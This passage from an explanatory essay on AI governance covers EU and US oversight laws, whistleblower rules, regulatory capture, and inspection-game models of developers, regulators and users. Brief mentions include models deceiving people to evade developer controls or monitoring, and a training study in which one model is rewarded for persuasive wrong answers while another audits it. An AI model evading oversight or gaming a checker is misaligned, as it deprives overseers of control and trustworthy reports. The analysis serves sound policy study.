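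Justiciability and accountability would let a patient whose tumour everyone missed demand a review, complain to an authority or sue. Critics of the EU's draft AI Act objected that it gave individuals no way to complain. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but the EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revision into national law.

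Finally, transparency applies to the oversight as well as the software. The hospital would have to disclose whether a radiologist examines each scan or only clicks "confirm", and whether the auditor used AI for the audit. Laux would also have the hospital publish its test results in a form that patients can understand.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors reduces expertise, because each new firm has to learn how the hospital and its software work. Suppose an auditor finds 40% of serious faults in its first year, 50% in its second and 60% in every later year. If a hospital changes auditors every three years, they find 50% on average, while a single auditor kept for nine years finds about 57%. If the new firms report everything they find, rotation is worthwhile only if the long-serving auditor would suppress more than about 12% of its findings. Laux suggests combining some rotation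 with a minimum standard of competence.

Limiting a skilled institution's powers creates a similar problem if those powers go to a less skilled one. Collective decisions may also make accountability harder, since a patient has more trouble establishing who was at fault when three doctors voted.

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives wherever they apply, but their effect on competence is less certain and, with rotation, can be negative. This limitation matters because experiments on human reviewers suggest that even well-motivated people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes. The principle of justification does the most to address this problem, since applying it would reveal a useless check before anyone relied on it. It may also be the hardest principle to adopt, because a hospital that tests its reviewers might learn that it can't defend buying the AI system.

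### What Article 14 now requires

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept most of the wording Laux analysed. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so the hospital whose radiologists found 2 in 10 of the missed tumours might well comply.

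Article 14 requires a collective decision in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate, although Hume and Bentham would probably have applied it to those authorities first.

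Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

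### Zero trust in companies

The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), published by the American advocacy group Accountable Tech with AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is based on distrust of AI companies. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every device each time it connects, even if it has connected safely before. The three groups accuse industry leaders of publicly calling for regulation while privately lobbying against meaningful accountability.

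Their framework has three principles. Governments should start by vigorously enforcing existing laws, such as those against discrimination and consumer fraud. New rules should be simple and draw bright lines. Companies should have to prove, at every stage from development to use, that their systems are not harmful.

The bright lines include bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition, social scoring and fully automated firing. An inspector enforcing the ban on automated firing would only have to establish that no human made the decision. She would not have to work out whether the software was accurate, which could take months and require expensive experts. Such rules also leave her less room to do favours, which gives some protection against a dishonest regulator. However, a ban also stops harmless or useful versions of whatever it covers.

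Accountable Tech uses drug approval as its example for the burden of proof. A manufacturer has to test a drug on animals and then in three phases of clinical trials before American regulators decide whether to approve it, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. Accountable Tech doesn't necessarily propose an equivalent agency for AI, and it accepts that a tool for detecting disease needs different tests from a general-purpose language model.

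The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 5 are dangerous. Tests clear 60 of the safe models and expose 3 of the dangerous ones, leaving 37 unresolved, of which 2 are dangerous. All 37 go on sale if the government must prove danger, but none do if companies must prove safety. Requiring proof of safety therefore deprives the public of 35 safe models to avoid 2 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 17.5 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. That seems unlikely for a scheduling assistant, but it is easy to believe for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

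The burden of proof also affects how good the tests become. A company that must prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests, because they would show that some of its 35 safe but unproven models are safe. It would gain little from learning more if it could sell any model that nobody had proved dangerous.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug company tests a product for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses, many of which its developer never thought of. Nobody can prove such a model harmless in all of them, so a regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough. That would restore much of the discretion that bright lines were meant to remove. The framework does little to check how regulators use this discretion, beyond publishing companies' documentation in a federal database.

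### Laws for the largest developers

American lawmakers started with much milder rules. After California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any.

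*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and other colleagues for the same think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The justification is that companies have much of the expertise and that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules. This approach resembles the base of Braithwaite's pyramid. But SB 53 gives officials no right to examine a model themselves, so California has more power to collect documents than to test whether they are true. Ziosi and her colleagues also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

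New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. Illinois has followed too.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each one and normally bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified.

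Three AI proposals were under consideration in Washington in the first week of December 2026, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations.

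The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

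One of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, comes close to restating the knave principle in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She wants a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

| Rule | Who produces the safety evidence | Who checks it | False statements | Whistleblowers | Who checks the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
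| SB 53 (California) | Developer | State officials, mostly on paper; no compulsory audit | Up to $1m per violation | Protects staff who work on safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | Courts decide on penalties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer | New state office | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations | General state labour law | Courts decide on penalties |
| EU code of practice | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | EU AI Office | For misleading the AI Office: up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower directive; signatories also undertake not to retaliate | EU Court of Justice can cancel or change fines |
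| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Developer and verification organizations | Verification organizations, under a Commerce Department regulator | Lying to a federal agency is already a crime | An earlier, broader draft had protections | Courts; stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer and verification organizations | The same, plus approval before release | Same existing crime | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Courts; stronger state laws survive |
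| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer and government evaluators | Commerce Department | Same existing crime, plus civil penalties for violating the Act | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Courts; stronger state laws survive |

Most of these rules leave the developer to produce much of the evidence, so officials in California, New York and Brussels are not independent checks. They may all rely on results from the same faulty test. Outside evaluators reduce this problem if they run their own tests. The SAFE AI Act would reduce it most, as long as the government's evaluators don't simply borrow the company's methods.

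The maximum fine for a false statement is also much higher in the EU than under SB 53. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Even if the state caught every lie, the fine alone would not deter one that was worth $2 million. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. Even if the AI Office had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the lie, that fine would outweigh a gain of almost €30 million. In both cases the company's reputation would also suffer, but only if somebody found out.

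What companies must report also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, the long draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed, so it could cover near misses that a regulator might learn from before harm occurs. But unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives people to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

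The last column of the table has changed most during 2026. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on outside auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained in an otherwise favourable analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the states would lose their powers immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. Bullock (2026) had written in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft from which the bill came was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would be harmful overall as written because it overrode so many state laws.

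None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. This is a Madisonian safeguard, since a federal regulator who became too friendly with developers could not stop California from enforcing its own rules. The drawback is that developers must answer to several governments at once.

### Protecting people who report

An employee who knows that her company falsified a safety test can give a regulator evidence from outside the company's official reports. Without her, the regulator may learn of the lie only after an accident, if at all. But the company controls her salary and often her shares, so she needs protection before she will speak.

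SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This applies the framework's third principle to employment, because the company, which holds most of the records, has the burden of proof.

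SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a falsified result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less helpful for dangerous conduct that breaks no rule. This gap is significant because AI developers often do dangerous things that no law yet forbids.

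New York's general labour law is broader in that it covers workers in any job. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that follow the code of practice also commit to reminding workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy.

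Federal whistleblower protection is patchier. It covers people who report securities fraud, for example, but no general rule protects private-sector employees who report a dangerous product. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft act incorporated whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan proposals. Such protections should cost little compared with testing a model. They would be especially valuable under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, whose verification organizations might otherwise see only what the developer shows them.

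### Cost and delay

Requiring approval before release can work badly if the regulator is too small. In comments on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Without them, CAISI could approve models with little checking, which would lower d, the share of harm that checking prevents, or delay their release, which would raise c, the cost.

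As a partial answer, the same comments suggest that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. It might be faster and more independent than a private industry that would have to be built from nothing. That seems right for a small number of very capable models. It would be far less practical for the thousands of hiring tools and diagnostic systems that the EU classes as high-risk, where governments can hardly avoid relying on private auditors or the companies themselves.

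The law can also cause delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. An office needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but the White House can act before Congress does. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

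### Capture

A regulated company may gain influence over the people who check it or over the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but developers could pay them.

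This puts the burden of proof on the government, almost the opposite of what Accountable Tech wanted. In the example of 100 models, the 37 with inconclusive tests would all go on sale, because the government could hardly show that any of them posed an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models even harder to stop.

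Anthropic answered that the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. The draft also barred payment that depended on an evaluation's results. That rule would prevent a crude bribe, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. The episode shows a developer trying to shape the law, as companies in every industry do, and journalists and advocates checking it, which they could do only because someone leaked the text.

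Supporters of private verification think competition can keep evaluators honest. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Laux also hopes competition would make overseers more skilled. But verifiers compete partly on leniency when developers choose them. They have more reason to compete on skill if the regulator assigns them and drops those whose clients later have accidents, though accidents may be too rare or come too late to reveal who did careless work.

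The developer would not pay government evaluators, but they might still hope to work for it later. People already move easily between government and AI developers. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and none suggests that anyone biased their conclusions. A regulator could still require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined, which would protect their independence but make evaluators harder to recruit.

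Schiff argued for a version of the same arrangement in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Monitors who share an office with developers will see more than those who read reports, but they will also form more friendships with the developers, which could weaken their independence. Laux's periodical mandates would help with this, but some expertise would be lost, as in the hospital example.

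### Small firms and large ones

Accountable Tech warns that complex oversight systems that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company itself or a contractor it hires, strengthen industry leaders and overburden small businesses. Compliance has fixed costs. If documents, lawyers and audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 10%. A large developer might therefore welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

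Lawmakers usually reply by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Great American AI Act set its threshold at $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A high threshold protects competition, but revenue can be a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it has many customers, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn its developer almost nothing. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the risk better, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

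Accountable Tech proposes a more radical remedy: barring the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI systems. That would limit the size of the leading firms directly, without depending on an auditor's honesty. But it would do little about a dangerous model from an independent developer, so a government worried about catastrophic risks would still need someone to test the models.

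## Formal models of trusting and checking developers

The calculation built on Hardin's argument treated the developer's honesty as a fixed number. But a developer may test more carefully when it expects an inspection, and an inspectorate that expects to find nothing may stop inspecting. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can be used to work out the results of these reactions.

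### The inspection game

Suppose a developer can test a new model properly or cut corners, and an inspector can check or stay away. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. Cutting corners saves the developer g, but it pays a fine F if the inspector checks. A check costs the inspector k. If she catches a violation, she gains B, which could be a bonus, a promotion or a better reputation. Assume that the fine is larger than the saving (F > g) and that the gain from catching a violation is larger than the cost of checking (B > k).

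| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cuts corners | Developer g − F, inspector B − k | Developer g, inspector 0 |
| Developer tests properly | Developer 0, inspector −k | Developer 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always skimps on testing, the inspector will check, so the developer will start testing properly. The inspector can then save money by not checking, which tempts the developer to skimp again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both choose at random with particular probabilities.

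Let y be the chance of an inspection. Cutting corners brings the developer g − yF on average, and testing properly brings it 0. If either were better, the developer would always choose it, so in equilibrium they must be equal:

g − yF = 0, which gives y = g/F

Let x be the chance that the developer cuts corners. The inspector must also be indifferent between checking, which brings her xB − k, and staying away, which brings 0:

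xB − k = 0, which gives x = k/B

In this example, the developer saves $10 million by cutting corners and is fined $40 million if caught. Each check costs the inspector $1 million, and catching a violation is worth $10 million to her. She then checks 25% of models, and the developer cuts corners on 10%. The table changes one of these invented dollar amounts at a time. Its last column shows the share of all models on which the developer cuts corners without being caught.

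| Case | Inspection rate (g/F) | Violation rate (k/B) | Uncaught violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Fine doubles to $80m | 12.5% | 10% | 8.75% |
| Cost of a check halves to $0.5m | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |
| Value of a catch doubles to $20m | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |
| Saving from cutting corners doubles to $20m | 50% | 10% | 5% |

In the model, doubling the fine halves the number of inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The larger fine deters developers at first. But inspectors then find fewer violations, so many checks are no longer worth their cost, and inspectors cut back until developers cheat as often as before. With fewer inspections, slightly more violations go uncaught. Making checks cheaper works better because inspectors then find them worthwhile even when violations are rare.

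Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police. The economist Gary Becker had earlier treated the chance of being caught as fixed, which implies that a larger penalty deters crime.

The result doesn't support small fines, because if the fine F is less than the gain g from cutting corners, a developer comes out ahead by cutting them even when an inspection is certain. SB 53's low maximum fine could leave a large developer in this position. Raising the fine above g makes deterrence possible, and the paradox applies only to further increases.

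### What the paradox depends on

The inspector in this game cares about catching violators and gets nothing from deterring them. If a law instead required her to check a random 26% of models, every developer would lose by cutting corners, so none would do it. With the doubled fine, 13% would be enough. A larger fine is therefore useful when inspectors can't respond to it by checking less, which is a good reason to make checks routine instead of letting the inspector decide based on whether she is likely to find anything.

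The inspector's reward must also not depend on the fine. If her office kept a quarter of every fine, doubling the fine F would double her reward B and halve violations, but it would also give her a reason to fine innocent companies.

Another assumption is that a check always exposes a violation. If a check exposes a violation only half the time, the inspection rate becomes g/(0.5F) and the violation rate becomes k/(0.5B). In the starting case, inspections rise from 25% to 50% and violations from 10% to 20%. This matters for AI because even a competent inspector may well miss a dangerous flaw.

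Finally, both sides must know each other's payoffs and respond to them exactly, which real people don't quite do. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game for 30 rounds. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs of Tsebelis's game from empirical studies and also concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

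In an experiment with 675 participants, inspectors even monitored more when a participant had deliberately chosen a high penalty. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) describes the experiment, in which one player could take money meant for the German Red Cross and another paid for a 25% to 85% chance of catching the theft. Catching a thief restored the donation, so the inspectors plausibly monitored more because they cared about the charity. Officials who believe in their work may likewise keep inspecting after fines go up. However, potential thieves did not expect more monitoring when they saw a higher penalty, so an inspectorate that wants to deter developers should probably publish how often it inspects.

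*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces exact calculation with imitation, so offenders and inspectors copy whoever is doing better. Crime and inspection then rise and fall in endless cycles, but the average crime rate over a cycle is still k/B. With a limited number of players, however, chance can eliminate the last offenders at a low point in the cycle, and very large penalties make this likely. Penalties can therefore deter crime in this model, but only because nobody in it commits a crime without copying someone else, whereas a developer can think of skipping a safety test without seeing a rival do it.

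### The same game in training

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to AI systems without assuming that they have interests. It defines a model's incentive to do something as training that makes that behaviour more likely. In the game, one AI system answers questions and another decides whether to send the answers for a closer check. Ordinary training can reward a persuasive wrong answer, and this reward replaces the developer's gain from cutting corners.

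Their equilibrium has the same form as the one above. A harsher penalty for bad answers reduces checking, while the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's payoffs. They also penalize the auditor for false alarms, which weakens its incentive to check. If a check lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and catching a bad answer raises it by 10, the share of bad answers is 10%. If each false alarm lowers the payoff by another 2, the share rises to (1 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 25%.

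Agarwal and colleagues concluded that fixed rewards would not keep both systems behaving well, so they built a controller that adjusts the rewards during training. They tested it on two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with one writing code and the other checking it. The controller reduced coding hallucinations by 52% compared with their best alternative. This supports changing an auditor's incentives as the system it checks adapts, though engineers can reset rewards during training in a way that no legislature could.

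### Trust as a decision not to check

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model a developer that is checked by its users instead of an inspector. They define trust as checking the developer less often. This definition is narrower than Hardin's because it leaves out the user's reasons, but it lets an observer measure trust.

A user and a developer meet for r rounds. The developer earns b_c each round the user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs the developer c per round, and an unsafe product brings it a punishment of v whenever the user adopts it. Users follow one of five strategies. The table gives the developer's average earnings per round for b_c = 4, c = 2, v = 1 and r = 10.

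| What the user does | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts and never checks | b_c − c = 2 | b_c − v = 3 |
| Never adopts | −c = −2 | 0 |
| Adopts, checks every round and leaves if the product is unsafe | b_c − c = 2 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.3 |
| Does the same, but checks only occasionally after several safe rounds | b_c − c = 2 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.3 |
| Does the same, but checks only occasionally after several unsafe rounds | b_c − c = 2 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.3 |

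When users trust unconditionally, a developer earns 3 per round by being unsafe and 2 by being safe. Users who check leave after one bad round, so over ten rounds the unsafe developer earns 3 once and then nothing, an average of 0.3 per round, which makes safety much more profitable.

Not every user has to check. If a share s of users check and the rest always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 0.3s + 3(1 − s), which is less than 2 when s is above about 37%. The remaining users, up to about 63%, then get safe products without the effort of checking. This is efficient, but it gives each user a reason to leave the checking to others.

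In the model, a check reveals an unsafe product after one round, which is an optimistic assumption. If the flaw stayed hidden for seven rounds, the developer's payoff would average 2.1, and the developer would do better by cutting corners even if every user checked. Users in the model can also leave, which Knowles and Richards's loan applicant cannot do.

### The drift back to unchecked trust

The users' payoffs explain why checking tends to fade. In the simulations of Bashir and colleagues, a safe product is worth 4 to a user in each round and an unsafe one costs her 0.8. A user who checks every round and leaves after the first bad one loses an average of only 0.08 to an unsafe developer, a saving of 0.72. But she pays for checking in every round, whether or not the developer is safe. If a check costs e, she does better than a user who always adopts without checking only when

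e < 0.72 × (share of developers that are unsafe)

This is the inspection game again, with users as the inspectors. When a check costs 0.1, checking every round is worthwhile only if more than 14% of developers are unsafe. At a cost of 0.5 the threshold rises to 69%, and above 0.72 checking every round is never worthwhile. Once checking has made developers safe, users see no benefit from continuing, so they stop, and cutting corners becomes profitable again. Occasional checks slow this process. A user who checks every round until she has seen three safe ones, and then a quarter of the time, has less than half the monitoring costs of one who always checks a safe developer. At a cost of 0.1 per check, her strategy is worthwhile once about 7% of developers are unsafe.

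The simulations, which set c at 0.5 and v at 0.1, follow this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety repeatedly rose and collapsed. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted the technology without checking, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned it.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error. These players sometimes tried strategies at random, so a few users kept checking when it no longer seemed worthwhile, and safe development persisted at higher costs. When players experimented 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. An inspectorate with a fixed programme of checks could have the same effect more reliably, since it would not depend on users checking at random.

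### Three places to end up

Bashir and colleagues found three simple long-run outcomes. In the first, nobody adopts AI and developers make unsafe products, which is stable whenever unsafe AI harms its users on balance. In the second, everybody adopts unsafe AI, which is stable when it benefits users on balance and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety (v < c). In the third, everybody adopts safe AI, which is stable when the punishment is larger than the cost of safety (v > c).

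In the worked example, v is 1 and c is 2, so widespread use of safe AI cannot last once users stop checking. Raising v to 2.5 would cut the unsafe developer's earnings from trusting users to 1.5, less than the 2 it could earn by being safe. Easy checking helps determine which of these outcomes users and developers reach, but it doesn't change which ones are stable.

Here, unlike in the inspection game, a larger punishment makes developers safer, because v falls on the developer automatically whenever someone uses an unsafe product, without anyone having to decide to impose it. Bashir and colleagues in effect assume a regulator who never gets tired, runs out of money or loses interest. If v is instead a fine multiplied by the chance that an inspector finds the flaw, raising the fine while inspections fall may leave v unchanged.

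The outcome in which everybody adopts unsafe AI is awkward for the public-trust approach, because adoption is as high as it could be. Users are content because they gain on balance, even if a developer's carelessness harms people outside the model. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) model how trust and controversy spread through a social network and reach a related conclusion. They find that a system with high trust can be fragile, and that whether trust recovers after a scandal depends on features such as how strongly one controversy contributes to the next and how long people remember controversies. Neither model supports using the level of trust to measure how well AI is governed.

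The payoffs also quantify Hardin's asymmetry. A user who wrongly trusts loses 0.8 per round. A user who wrongly refuses to adopt misses out on 4, but one who adopts a safe product and checks it unnecessarily loses only the amount deducted for checking.

### When the regulator can shirk

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as players with their own interests. Users choose whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to do their job or save the expense. In one numerical example, a regulator receives 4 when a user adopts AI, and doing her job costs 0.5, so she earns 3.5 by working and 4 by shirking. Fining developers more heavily doesn't help, because it gives her no incentive to work.

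One of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues modeled was a bonus for regulators who caught unsafe developers. If unsafe AI was still somewhat useful, behavior cycled. Regulators did their job and developers became safe, but regulators then had few developers to catch and earned few bonuses, so they stopped working until unsafe products returned. If unsafe AI did users more harm than good, adoption never took hold.

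The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only where that record was good. A shirking regulator then earns 0 instead of 4, so it does better by working, which earns 3.5. Trust in AI becomes stable because users are ready to withdraw it where regulators are bad. But if regulation costs 5 instead of 0.5, a working regulator earns −1 and prefers to shirk. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for advanced AI, because evaluators need a lot of computing power and have to compete with developers for staff. They suggest that governments subsidize promising evaluators and build their own capacity to assess models.

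The second remedy assumes that a regulator loses income when people avoid AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which builds on the same game, suggests that the money could come from taxes on AI products, or from governments that invest more in regulation as use grows. Such a regulator has a strong reason to keep users confident. In the model she can do that only by doing her job, because users see her record. In practice she might find it easier to hide her failures, the danger Maggetti and Busuioc warned about, so somebody independent of her would have to compile the record.

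### Paying for vigilance

Some proposals in Congress rely on private verification organizations, so it matters how the government or developers pay them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators in which companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding how safe to be. A good regulator spends 1 unit on staff and tools and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a bad one spends nothing and catches none.

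Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely when they see a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and loses 1, while a bad regulator breaks even. In the simulations, regulators learned not to make the effort, and companies stayed unsafe where incentives for safety were most needed.

Suppose instead that the government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if she misses unsafe behaviour. The good regulator now keeps 0.2 after her costs, even though she has nobody to catch. The bad one loses her payment because she fails to notice that the companies she oversees are unsafe. Many regulators in the simulations became good, although some grew complacent after a long period of safety. Where the risks were low, good regulators slowed companies down unnecessarily.

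This scheme depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed, which it always does in the basic version. If it discovered only one miss in ten, a bad regulator would keep her payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 10, instead of 1, to make good work worthwhile. Private verification therefore still needs a public body that can test models itself, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

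### Conditions without values

These models are most useful for identifying conditions that matter, such as whether the expected punishment exceeds the cost of safety and whether anyone still has a reason to check developers who seem to be behaving well. A government can't use them to determine whether an actual developer meets those conditions. Bashir and colleagues chose a value of 4 for a safe product to study how the model behaves, and did not estimate it from any company's accounts. An inspectorate could measure the cost of its checks, but would have more trouble finding out what a developer gains by skipping them.

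Imitation is also a doubtful assumption for the most advanced AI. Each frontier developer has only a few competitors to copy, and Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan further ahead than their model assumes. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies, which could make cutting corners more tempting. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, argues that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. A company that believed this would have its own reason to be careful.

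Most importantly, monitoring does not change what the players want in any of these games. The models therefore omit crowding out and cannot show whether it would cancel the gains from checking.

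## Experiments on people who are checked and people who check

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), Bruno Frey agreed with Hume that a constitution has to restrain people who would exploit others. But he argued that honest people, who live under the same rules, may take harsh ones as a sign that the state distrusts them. A woman who declares all her income because she thinks it is right may feel less obliged to do so after the tax office treats her as a suspect. If many taxpayers react like this, rules designed for knaves could produce more of them, and the office would have to spend more on audits to collect the same money.

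Frey and other economists collected some evidence for this outside the laboratory. As Deschamps and Pénin (2014) recount in *La construction d'une sanction*, taxpayers seem to cheat less where the authorities don't assume they cheat, and Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered money. Neither result is conclusive, because tax officials may be more trusting where people were already honest, and paying someone to live near a waste site is not a check on her conduct. In a laboratory, experimenters can compare the same people's behavior with and without a control.

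### A minimum that backfired

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a game for two strangers. An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give the principal, who receives two for every point given. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave her free or impose a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. A selfish agent gives as little as she is allowed to, so a principal who took the knave principle literally would always impose the minimum.

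Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum gift. With a minimum of 10, agents gave 23 points on average when left free and 17.5 when controlled, so the principal earned 46 points without control and only 35 with it. With a minimum of 5, control cut the average gift by about half, from 25 points to 12. With a minimum of 20, the loss largely disappeared because the least generous agents had to give much more than they wanted to. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the control as a signal of distrust.

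A small reconstruction shows why the weakest control did the most harm. Suppose that a share s of agents is selfish, and that the others give willingly but reduce their gift by h when someone controls them. Imposing a minimum of m then raises the average gift only if

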